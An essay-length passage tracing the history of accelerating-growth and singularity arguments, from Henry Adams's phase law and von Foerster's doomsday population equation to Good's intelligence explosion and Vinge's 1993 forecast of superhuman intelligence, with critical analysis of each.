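Clancy's point about a few valuable years applies the essay to AI and uses one of its estimates to argue against its conclusion. According to *Technology Speed Limits*, the view that developers should "buy time" for safety measures is now widespread in the leading AI companies. By contrast, the online post that quotes Alexander likens von Neumann's closing advice to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The comparison is loose, because many alignment researchers are looking for a general technical solution, while von Neumann wrote that any attempt to find "automatically safe channels" for progress must lead to frustration.

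In *For Progress, There Is No Cure*, the business writer Peter Hinssen applies the essay to the power of large technology companies. He reads it as saying that people can't and shouldn't stop technological change. The sentence he quotes supports only "can't", since in it von Neumann predicts that "the counsel of restraint is unlikely to be heeded". Hinssen has also adopted "For progress there is no cure" as a personal motto, though the line compares progress to an illness.

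AI development shows the kind of competition that von Neumann feared. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, restrained only by money and physical limits. In June 2026 he saw little sign of an arms control agreement. In September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with incidents. These are small decisions in von Neumann's sense, though it is too early to know whether they are correct.

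### The essay and the remark

The essay and Ulam's report of the conversation both start from the idea that technology is accelerating towards a limit, but they differ about what follows. Von Neumann's most hopeful answer in the essay is that humanity will come through, while the remark Ulam reported was that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue.

The essay and the singularity remark do not strictly contradict each other, because people can survive a crisis and live in a completely different way afterwards. Von Neumann wrote in the essay that even smaller technological changes than those he expected "profoundly transform political and social relationships". But the day-to-day judgment he proposed works only if tomorrow is enough like today for experience to be useful. If familiar human affairs stopped at some point, that method might work until then and fail afterwards. The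 essay is better evidence of what von Neumann believed, since he wrote and published it himself, although he may have been more cautious in a business magazine than with a friend.

Ulam could have connected the two, but he cites the essay (item 120 in the obituary's bibliography) only on climate control, where he borrows its phrase "the great globe itself" to describe the scale of what nuclear energy might do to the atmosphere. Von Neumann had proposed changing the climate by spreading coloured matter on ice, not by using nuclear energy. He wrote that human effects had reached the scale of "the great globe itself" to explain why further acceleration had become so dangerous, and climate was only part of that explanation. Ulam left out the warning and presented the prospect as a way for the human race to extend its control over nature. He may also have kept von Neumann's words but changed what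 they referred to when he reported other things von Neumann told him.

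## Arguments that history is speeding up, from Henry Adams to von Foerster

Ulam gave no date for the singularity, and von Neumann declined to say when his crisis would end. Others who thought history was accelerating were less careful and gave dates. The American historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 that human thought would reach its limit in 1921. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois published an equation in which the world's population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. These arguments help in judging the remark because Adams and the Illinois researchers had to say what was accelerating and by what rule, and Ulam did neither.

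### Henry Adams's square roots

In *The Education of Henry Adams*, privately printed in 1907, Adams (1838–1918) proposed a "law of acceleration". By his rough figures, the power that people got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Growth with a fixed doubling time, however, does not become infinite at any particular date.

Adams arrived at a last date in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after Henry's death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams 1919). The title refers to the phase rule of the American physicist Willard Gibbs, which gives the conditions under which forms of a substance, such as ice, water and steam, can exist together. Gibbs's rule does not include time, and Adams took from it mainly the picture of a substance that changes form abruptly. He believed human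 thought had done the same. In his account, it passed from a Religious Phase to a Mechanical one around 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, and was passing into an Electric Phase around 1900, with the dynamo and radium.

To time these changes, Adams first tried the comet of 1843, which fell towards the sun at an increasing speed and swung round it in a few hours. He rejected the comparison because the comet accelerated too slowly. By his estimate, the force at society's disposal was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800, having "doubled ten times over". He turned instead to what he called the electric law of squares. The average motion of each phase would be the square of the motion of the phase before, and each phase would last for the square root of the time that the previous one had lasted. With 300 years for the Mechanical Phase, the sequence runs as follows:

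- The Religious Phase lasts 300² = 90,000 years and ends in 1600.
- The Mechanical Phase lasts 300 years and ends in 1900.
- The Electric Phase lasts √300, or about 17.3 years (Adams wrote seventeen and a half), and ends in 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase, in which people would think in pure mathematics, lasts √17.3, or about 4.2 years, and ends in 1921.

This last phase would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities". Adams imagined that Thought might then stop flowing, leaving the long stationary period that the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or that people might gain "control of cosmic forces on a cosmic scale", with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour. Human affairs as Adams knew them could not have continued in either case, so his forecast does resemble the remark.

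Adams's arithmetic is correct, but he had no reason to stop at the fourth phase. The next one would last √4.2, or about 2.04 years, and the ones after it about 1.43, 1.20, 1.09 and 1.05 years. Repeated square roots of any number above 1 approach 1, not 0, so every phase lasts more than a year and the sequence never ends. If the rule had held, thought would by now have gone through more than a hundred phases since 1900 and would be starting a new one about once a year.

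A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60. If Adams had counted in months, the Electric Phase would have lasted five years and the Ethereal Phase less than eight months, and thought would have reached its limit in August 1905, more than three years before he wrote the essay. If he had counted in centuries, the two phases would have lasted 173 and 132 years, and the end would have come in about 2205. The date of 1921 is meaningless unless the year, as a unit, has some special connection with the history of ideas.

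Adams tested the date against one change in his assumptions. If the Mechanical Phase ran to 2000 instead of 1900, the later phases would last 20 and about 4.5 years, and the end would come in "about 2025". He called the effect on the last term negligible. Its length did change little, but the end of thought moved 104 years later. The date in the Illinois paper is close to 2025 only by coincidence.

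It is hard to tell how seriously Adams meant any of this. His brother wrote that Henry loved paradox and liked to startle his guests, but was also intensely serious about his philosophy. In the essay, Adams comments on 1921 with "It may well be!" and leaves it to physicists to find a better formula if the facts do not fit his.

### Forecast curves in the 1950s

By the time von Neumann and Ulam were talking, people usually made the argument with a graph. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein published one in "Where To?", an article for the magazine *Galaxy* (1952). He combined power use, transport speed, the number of scientists and much else into one "curve of human achievement", and drew four ways of extending it. It could flatten at once, flatten gradually, continue in a straight line, or keep getting steeper. Heinlein insisted on the fourth. According to Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein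 Predicts the Future… of 2000!*, he thought comparing 1952 with 1900 gave a reasonable idea of what 2000 would be like.

Gizmodo's *Robert Heinlein's predictions for the Year 2000 (from 1952)* lists his first prediction as interplanetary travel "waiting at your front door". He expected people to have explored the solar system by 2000 and to carry telephones in their handbags. Only the prediction about telephones came true. A single curve of achievement can't explain that difference, because it averages technologies that were about to take off with ones that were about to stall.

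The blog Observational Epidemiology (2018) argues more sharply that starting the graph in 1900 spoils it, because that year came at the end of a huge burst of invention. Extending the curve back a couple of decades would have thrown it off completely. The blog attributes the mood of the 1950s to many technologies happening to be in the steep middle part of their growth at once. If so, people at the time correctly noticed that everything was changing fast but mistook a cluster of separate spurts for a law.

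The engineer G. Harry Stine answered this in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). He accepted that the speed of each kind of vehicle rises sharply and then levels off. The aeroplane went from 30 miles per hour in 1903 to 500 in the late 1930s and twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s, after which its speed began to level off. But the ballistic rocket was already taking over. Because each new kind of vehicle started from a new concept and gained speed faster than the last, the combined speed curve for all vehicles kept getting steeper.

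This is a better argument than Heinlein's, since it explains how growth could continue even though each part of it stops. But it depends on a faster vehicle appearing each time, and the curve is no guarantee that one will. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 25,000 miles per hour in 1969, and nobody went faster in the rest of the century. Stine's energy forecast was even further off. *PREDICTION*, a critical note on naive extrapolation, quotes him as forecasting that by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the whole sun produces. The sun's output is about twenty trillion times what all of humanity uses now.

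The biophysicist Platt (1965), however, expected the curves to level off. He compared them with a colony of bacteria, which doubles in every generation until it begins to run out of food, and with a boy who stops growing when he reaches manhood, though his accomplishments are only beginning. He thought that once communication and travel had unified the world, there was not much further to go in that direction. Von Neumann's essay described a similar natural limit, the size of the earth, but he expected reaching it to bring a crisis rather than the stability Platt foresaw.

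### The equation for doomsday

Heinlein and Stine drew curves that got steeper, but neither had an equation. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in *Science*, presented one and gave a reason for it. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist who worked with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot in an electrical engineering department.

They began with the simplest law of population. If N is the number of individuals and a is the yearly birth rate minus the death rate, then

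dN/dt = aN.

If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and are easier for predators to catch. The population then levels off, as fruit flies in a milk bottle do.

Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that the opposite could be true of people, and they put it in terms of game theory. Creatures that cannot communicate compete in a game with many players, in which one player's gain is roughly another's loss. Creatures that can communicate form coalitions, and in the end the whole population may act as one player in a two-person game against nature. More members make a more versatile coalition, so a larger population could grow faster in percentage terms, not slower. They therefore let a increase with N:

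a = a₀N^(1/k), which gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

The easiest case to follow is k = 1, where the growth of the population is proportional to its square. Dividing both sides by N² shows that the inverse of the population, 1/N, falls by the same amount a₀ every year. Anything that falls by the same amount every year hits zero on a definite date. When 1/N is zero, N is infinite. The general solution is

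N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t₀ is the date of the infinity and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k. This is *hyperbolic growth*. For k = 1 it has a pole at t₀, not an essential singularity.

The doubling time in this formula is always about half the time left. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the population would double in about 33 years, then in 17, then in 8, and so on. These intervals never add up to more than 67 years, so the population can double an unlimited number of times before the date, which Adams's square roots did not allow. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives later doubling times of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

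To find the constants, the Illinois group collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They threw out those that seemed merely to copy other estimates, and left 1958 itself out of the calculation. The best fit gave

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The estimates differed from the curve by about 7 percent on average. Because k is so close to 1, the simple case above closely approximates the fitted curve.

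0.87 of a year falls in the middle of November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. "It was a joke," the population biologist Joel Cohen told Alice Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Cohen pointed to the error range of five and a half years either way, which runs from 2021 to 2032. The birthday also happened to fall on a Friday in 2026.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran the formula backwards. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They cheerfully acknowledged this, explaining that their assumption about communication loses its meaning at such distances. The formula also fails close to t₀. The population reaches one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before t₀, and then has to double in less than six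 hours, although a pregnancy takes nine months. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death".

Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite. In the paper's subtitle, they predicted this only if population "grows as it has grown", and they ended the paper with a plea for birth control. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, and estimated that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explains that von Foerster used the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth must lead to.

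### How long the formula worked

The table below compares the formula's mid-year values with United Nations estimates. The last estimate is from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

World population stayed ahead of the predictions of von Foerster's doomsday formula for thirty years, although writers often treat the paper as an instant failure. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence between the formula and actual population to the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) has it becoming evident from the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Alice Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began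 to falter around 1993.

The later two dates are compatible. Population growth fell below the rate the formula required around the mid-1970s, so the world's lead over the formula began to shrink, and it ran out in about 1993. The titles in *Papers on World Population*, by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby, fit this timeline. The mathematician James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975, and Umpleby wrote in 1987 that world population was still ahead of schedule.

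Thirty years of success is respectable for a forecast of this kind, but it is weak evidence for the singularity. A hyperbola and a steady exponential look much alike when the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity is far away. They differ most in the last few decades before that date, which is when the formula failed. By 2002 it implied that world population would grow by 4 percent a year, a rate very few countries have ever reached through births alone.

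According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity*, critics at the time complained that the equation lacked a model and was suspiciously simple. The first complaint is only half fair, since the idea of coalitions was a model of sorts. But the equation's fit to the data does not support that idea, because any process in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the population gives the same curve, whether the reason is cooperation, invention or something else. Von Foerster and his colleagues showed that a hyperbola described the data and offered a plausible explanation, but they did not test the explanation separately.

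Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The paper does discuss smaller families at length, but it assumes that a control mechanism would have to bring them about. That assumption was wrong. The world's birth rate has fallen by roughly half since 1960, as the paper urged, and although some governments pushed hard, most of the fall came from couples deciding for themselves.

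### Yakovenko's repair

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined the formula using modern data covering 10,000 BCE to 2023. His main tool is a graph of 1/N instead of N, on which hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line falling toward zero. This makes it easy to see where the pattern begins and ends.

Yakovenko finds that hyperbolic growth began much later than the Illinois group thought. Until about 3000 BCE growth was roughly exponential, and so slow that the population took 2,800 years to grow by a factor of 2.7. It then gradually sped up. Only from about 1700 does 1/N, where N is the population, fall along a steep straight line, which he projects would reach zero in 2030, making the population infinite. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and supports this with the finding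 that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000.

If Yakovenko is right, three centuries of coal and oil produced the pattern, and it is not a law of human history. The 1960 formula fits early population poorly, which supports his view. It gives about 95 million people in the year 1, whereas *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) puts the figure at about 300 million.

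After 2000 the points on his graph bend away from the line and miss zero. To describe the bend, Yakovenko replaces the time left, t₀ − t, with a quantity that cannot vanish:

N = C / √((t₀ − t)² + τ²).

Far from t₀ the extra term τ hardly matters, and the curve is close to the old hyperbola. Near t₀ the term dominates, and the curve reaches a rounded peak instead of going to infinity. The best fit has C = 2.63 × 10¹¹ and τ = 32 years, which gives a peak of C/τ, about 8.2 billion people, in 2030. In mathematical terms, he has moved the pole off the real time axis and into the complex plane, 32 years from the axis.

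He explains τ by the length of a human life. In hyperbolic growth, the time over which the population changes substantially equals the time left before the date when the population would become infinite. A century before that date, for example, the growth time is 100 years. But a society cannot keep renewing itself faster than its members live and die, so the pattern has to fail when the time left is about as long as a life. The shortest growth time in his formula is 2τ, or 64 years. He compares this with turbulence, where the same pattern of swirls repeats at smaller and smaller scales until viscosity smooths it out. Von Neumann had added viscosity to his equations for shocks for a similar purpose.

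The length of a human life is an attractive explanation for why some cutoff had to come, but a less convincing one for why this particular cutoff came. Yakovenko fitted τ to the population figures first and noticed its resemblance to a lifespan afterwards. The formula includes none of the factors demographers usually cite, such as falling child mortality, schooling for girls, contraception and the cost of raising children in cities. The length of a life also didn't require the average number of children per woman to fall, as it did, from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two in 2024.

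Recent figures also cast doubt on his forecast. The formula implies growth of about 0.4 percent in 2026, but Statistics Times gives 0.83 percent and a population of 8.30 billion on 1 July, which is already above his peak. Yakovenko warned that he had fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. But DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) reports an increase of 69 million people a year, and at that rate the population would pass his peak by the end of 2025 even starting from his own figure of 8.06 billion for 2023. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Growth is slowing, as he says, but the symmetrical peak comes from the formula he chose.

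*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general law of growth by keeping only the first two terms of a series. This approximation holds only while the population is small on the scale of the model. The population grows large as the predicted date of 2026 approaches, and the approximation fails before the formula reaches infinity. The predicted date therefore came from the part of the curve where the derivation no longer applied.

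Johansen and Sornette drew a more dramatic conclusion from the same kind of mathematics. They fitted population and economic growth to curves with a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a transition to "a qualitatively new behaviour" that humanity might already have entered. On this reading, growth that fits such a curve has to turn into something else because it cannot become infinite. This is the most defensible version of the argument and is quite close to what Ulam wrote, but it is much weaker than it sounds. For population, the new behaviour turned out to be smaller families, and most people lived through the change without noticing that growth had left the curve.

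### A cancelled singularity

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argued that the failure went far beyond a population forecast. He started from the world economy, which had also grown roughly hyperbolically. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that world output from the year 1 to 1973 grew roughly as 1/(t₀ − t)², so each time the years left until t₀ halved, population doubled and output quadrupled.

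Alexander explains both curves with one feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. The loop broke at its last step in the twentieth century, when people no longer had more children as they grew richer. Machines replaced the missing workers but couldn't replace the missing inventors. From about 1960 the economy's doubling time stopped shrinking, and growth settled at a fairly steady rate. In Alexander's account, slower population growth had cancelled the economic singularity as well.

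He thought AI could bring it back. If money can buy machines that do research, then ideas produce wealth, the wealth buys more machines, and the machines produce more ideas. This would restore the loop without people having more children. The machines would not have to be much cleverer than people, as long as more money kept buying more research.

Whether this leads to hyperbolic growth depends on how hard the next idea is to find. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that output, and with it the number of artificial researchers, is proportional to A. Suppose also that each of them adds to technology at a rate proportional to A^φ. Then, for some constant c,

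dA/dt = cA^(1 + φ).

If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and the equation has the same form as von Foerster's, so technology becomes infinite at a definite date. If φ is zero, growth is exponential. If φ is negative, later discoveries are harder because people have already made the easy ones, and growth is slower than exponential, however many machines do research. For example, with φ = −0.5, technology grows only as the square of time.

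There is some evidence for a negative φ. Rich countries have employed many more researchers since 1960, but their economies have not grown faster. Alexander mentions this difficulty, but it weakens his argument more than he admits. If many more human researchers failed to speed up growth, a shortage of people may not be what stopped the acceleration, and adding artificial researchers might only keep growth at its present rate. However, AI could increase the amount of research far more than universities ever did, and could also build machines to do the rest of the work, a possibility this simple model leaves out. Growth could then be extremely fast for a long time, but it would still not be infinite, because experiments take time to run and factories and power stations take time to build.

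Alexander also wrote, incorrectly, that von Foerster's equation last held in 1960. The population stayed above the equation's curve until the early 1990s, and the break in the growth rate came in the 1970s. This does not affect the argument about the loop, but it means that the growth pattern did not end in the year it was discovered.

### Whether any of them knew of the remark

Adams died in 1918, when von Neumann was fourteen. Heinlein's article came out six years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, so Heinlein could not have read the remark in print. Adams could have influenced von Neumann, since *The Education of Henry Adams* was a famous book and von Neumann read a great deal of history, but there is no evidence that von Neumann or Ulam knew Adams's essay on phases.

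The circumstantial case for a link to von Neumann is strongest for von Foerster. His 1960 paper appeared two years after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, wrote of an "interesting singularity" in the growth of the human race, and used the game theory that von Neumann had founded. Von Foerster had also edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, whose early meetings von Neumann attended. Yet the paper's references name neither von Neumann nor Ulam. The paper does cite *Fortune*, but for a 1959 article in connection with the market for baby goods, not for von Neumann's "Can We Survive Technology?". Yakovenko's 31 references don't name either man, and Alexander doesn't mention them in his argument. Several of these writers arrived at a singularity by fitting a curve to figures, which anyone with the figures could have done.

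## Good, Vinge and the change from fast progress to superhuman intelligence

In von Foerster's equation, population reached infinity because people produced more people. I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who had worked on German ciphers with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described a runaway process with a different cause, machines that design better machines. He did not use population figures or fit a curve. Vernor Vinge later made this cause part of his definition of the Singularity, and then had to decide whether the conversation Ulam reported had been about the same thing.

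### A lecture at IBM

On 17 December 1958, seven months after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann appeared, Good lectured at an IBM research laboratory in New York State. IBM printed the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). Most of it is about an early artificial neural network that was supposed to learn to tell squares from circles.

Near the end, Good asks how much money artificial brains deserve. He supposes that a machine good enough to design a better one might cost $100 million. Once it existed, an "explosion" would "clearly occur", and people would hand over every problem of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on the machines, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

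Good also suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a "critical size". If so, there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore valued research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it was developed at all within a century. That gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

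### The argument premise by premise

The version that people quote is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up one paragraph near the beginning of a long paper:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
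4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first two premises show only that the machine would be a better designer than any person. Good needs it to design something better than itself, and he omits the step that connects the two. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people should be able to design a better machine. That machine would be a better designer still, and so on. This reasoning works if better designs exist and if a machine with greater general intelligence is also better at designing machines.

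Good compares the machine with "any man", but thousands of engineers would have worked on its design, with an industry behind them. A machine could beat each of them and still make slower progress than all of them together. The 1959 report avoids this difficulty because its scenario has a great many good machines. Whoever had paid for the first could presumably make copies for much less, and a thousand copies might well outdo the engineers.

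Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be "left far behind" is already contained in his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything has left people behind before it designs anything. The intelligence explosion would then keep widening the gap. A lot therefore depends on whether anyone can build the first machine, which is the subject of most of the paper. Good proposed a very large artificial neural network whose elements might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, and he worked out a speculative theory of how overlapping groups of brain cells store meanings.

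Good also considered the economics of ultraintelligent machines. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth 100,000 million pounds or more to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that, if people could build one, they could make it ultraintelligent for twice the cost.

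By 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1959 he had wanted a longer transition, but he opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on the machine's "early construction". He expected it to help people with the dangers created "by microbes and men". This is hard to reconcile with his proviso that the machine be docile, because people would rely on the machine to explain how to control it, and they could trust the explanation only if they already controlled it.

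### Whether the gains grow or shrink

When Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumed, without saying so, that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy to find. His argument shows that the second machine would be better than the first, but not by how much.

Suppose that design ability could be measured on a scale where the best human team scores 100, and that the first machine improvement adds 10 points. (No such scale exists, but the example needs only the pattern.) Let r be the size of each gain divided by the gain before it. After n generations the score is

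100 + 10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹).

| Generations | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 232 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 1,233 |
| 20 | 120.00 | 300 | 66,585 |

If each gain is half the last, the machines' scores never exceed 120. If each gain is one and a half times the last, their scores soon far exceed the human score. Good's premises allow both outcomes. The ratio of each gain to the last, r, is like the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off in a lump of uranium. The reaction dies out if that number is below one and grows if it is above one.

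Shrinking gains need not be reassuring, however, because they could still add up to something far beyond human intelligence. When r is below 1, the total approaches 100 + 10/(1 − r), which is 200 at r = 0.9 and 1,100 at r = 0.99.

The table counts generations, not years. If every generation took a year, growth would be only roughly exponential even for r = 1.5. To reach infinity by a finite date, the generations also have to get shorter, as von Foerster's doubling times did. If the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. But with r = 0.5, even infinitely many generations would only lead to 120. Generations that come faster and faster are therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion, because each could also bring a smaller gain than the last.

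Real technologies tend to have a high r at first and a low one later, as Stine's vehicles did. Marc Millis describes the same pattern in an introductory essay in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the proceedings of the symposium where Vinge gave his paper. An intelligence explosion could also level off, and the level of intelligence it reached would be what mattered.

Good guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. He was arguing that money can make up for a lack of ingenuity, but the comparison also implies that ingenuity alone could reduce the number of parts by a factor of 10,000. That is a large but finite room for improvement, and he offers no evidence for the figures.

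Economic growth has not sped up since 1960 even though the number of researchers has grown, which is a reason to expect shrinking gains. But those researchers all had ordinary human brains. In Good's argument the researchers themselves become more intelligent, and there is no historical record of that.

### Whether Good took the idea from von Neumann

The word "singularity" does not appear in Good's 1959 report or his 1965 paper. He cites von Neumann once in the report, on getting reliable results from unreliable components, and not at all in the paper, which lists more than a hundred references. For the intelligence explosion, Good refers readers to three pieces of his own: a 1951 book review, the 1959 report, and a 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence. If the review already contained the idea, he had it seven years before Ulam's sentence was published.

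Turing is a more likely influence on Good. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below the critical size and grows if it is above. Turing asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", so that one idea put into it would set off many more. Good knew Turing well, and his own terms "explosion" and "critical size" fit the same analogy.

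Good's argument therefore seems to have developed independently of the conversation between von Neumann and Ulam. Ulam wrote that technology was accelerating but did not explain why, whereas Good described a process that could cause acceleration, in which each machine designs a better one.

### Vinge's definition

From the start, Vinge combined the word "singularity" with Good's cause, superhuman intelligence. He first used the term on a panel in 1982, and Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* calls the *Omni* article of January 1983 his "first in-print fling" at the subject. The passage in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction begins by predicting that "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", and says that history will reach "a kind of singularity" when this happens.

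Vinge also described a problem for science fiction writers like himself. He wrote that they could no longer work out a believable interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed "a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible. His article treats nuclear war as something that might postpone a break in history, whereas von Neumann thought nuclear energy was the most likely cause of one.

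Vinge had been writing about the Singularity for ten years when he included Ulam's sentence in a paper as an early mention of the idea. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary quotes, he mentioned the obituary and recalled that NASA had asked him for a talk in 1992 or 1993, and that he had tried to look at precursors for the resulting paper. He may have known the obituary earlier, but he did not present his idea as a development of von Neumann's.

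That paper is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). It gives four ways in which superhuman intelligence could arise:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as a single entity.
- The links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

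Only the first is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. Vinge called the middle two "Intelligence Amplification" and thought they were probably the easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Even in 1993, he wrote, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He had hoped this route would also be safer, but he was not convinced. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" with all their evolved competitive instincts, and a mind built from nothing might be kinder.

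### The forecast for 2005 to 2030

Vinge expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, but the wider range has four years left.

Vinge's forecast rests mainly on the steady growth of computer hardware. No date on a curve of steady doubling is special, but the curve passes any fixed level at a definite time. Vinge used the computing power of the human brain as that level. This is a much better basis for a date than how steep the curve feels, as long as somebody knows how much computing power the brain has.

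Vinge describes a workshop in August 1992 where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Most participants expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the machines could have been short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubled every 18 months, the smaller gap would close in about 2007 and the larger one in about 2042, so a disagreement by a factor of ten million moves the date by only 35 years. Forecasts from hardware therefore look more reliable than the knowledge behind them. They also leave out software, which Vinge expected to involve many false starts, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

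Vinge described how the forecast might fail. Hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever wake up. This is the case of shrinking gains in the table above, where design gets harder faster than the designers' tools improve. Processor clock speeds did stop rising quickly in about 2005, but mostly because of heat, and chips went on gaining components, so his sign of failure did not clearly appear.

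Vinge also listed signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would spread faster. When he began writing, his ideas took decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months. He admitted that this "could just be me losing my imagination as I get old".

### Why our models would fail

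Vinge supports the claim about prediction by comparing people with animals. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because every variation has to be tried out in the real world. People can run the trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from human history as people are from animals. At that point, he writes, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

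This mixes a claim about speed with a claim about quality, which Vinge separates later in the paper. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind running very fast. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind. He illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would gain any human insight. Weak superhumanity would not make prediction impossible, because a forecaster could try to imagine what human scientists would do with ten thousand more years and then compress the result into a short period. The forecast would probably be bad, but no worse than a forecast of the year 12,000. The argument that human models must fail therefore depends on strong superhumanity.

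Even then they need not fail completely. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, people might know what a superhuman mind was trying to achieve without foreseeing its methods. They might also rely on the laws of physics, which would still apply to it. Vinge himself says a good deal about the world after the Singularity, so he evidently thought people could make educated guesses about the "unknowable". He expects minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves, and human-level programs doing humble jobs inside larger ones.

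Vinge describes the speed of the change inconsistently. He calls it "an exponential runaway", but progress that produces more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale" is faster than exponential and resembles hyperbolic growth. He also compares the Singularity to the shock in a compressible flow, which moves closer as an object passes the critical speed. But a real shock has some thickness, as von Neumann knew from his own work.

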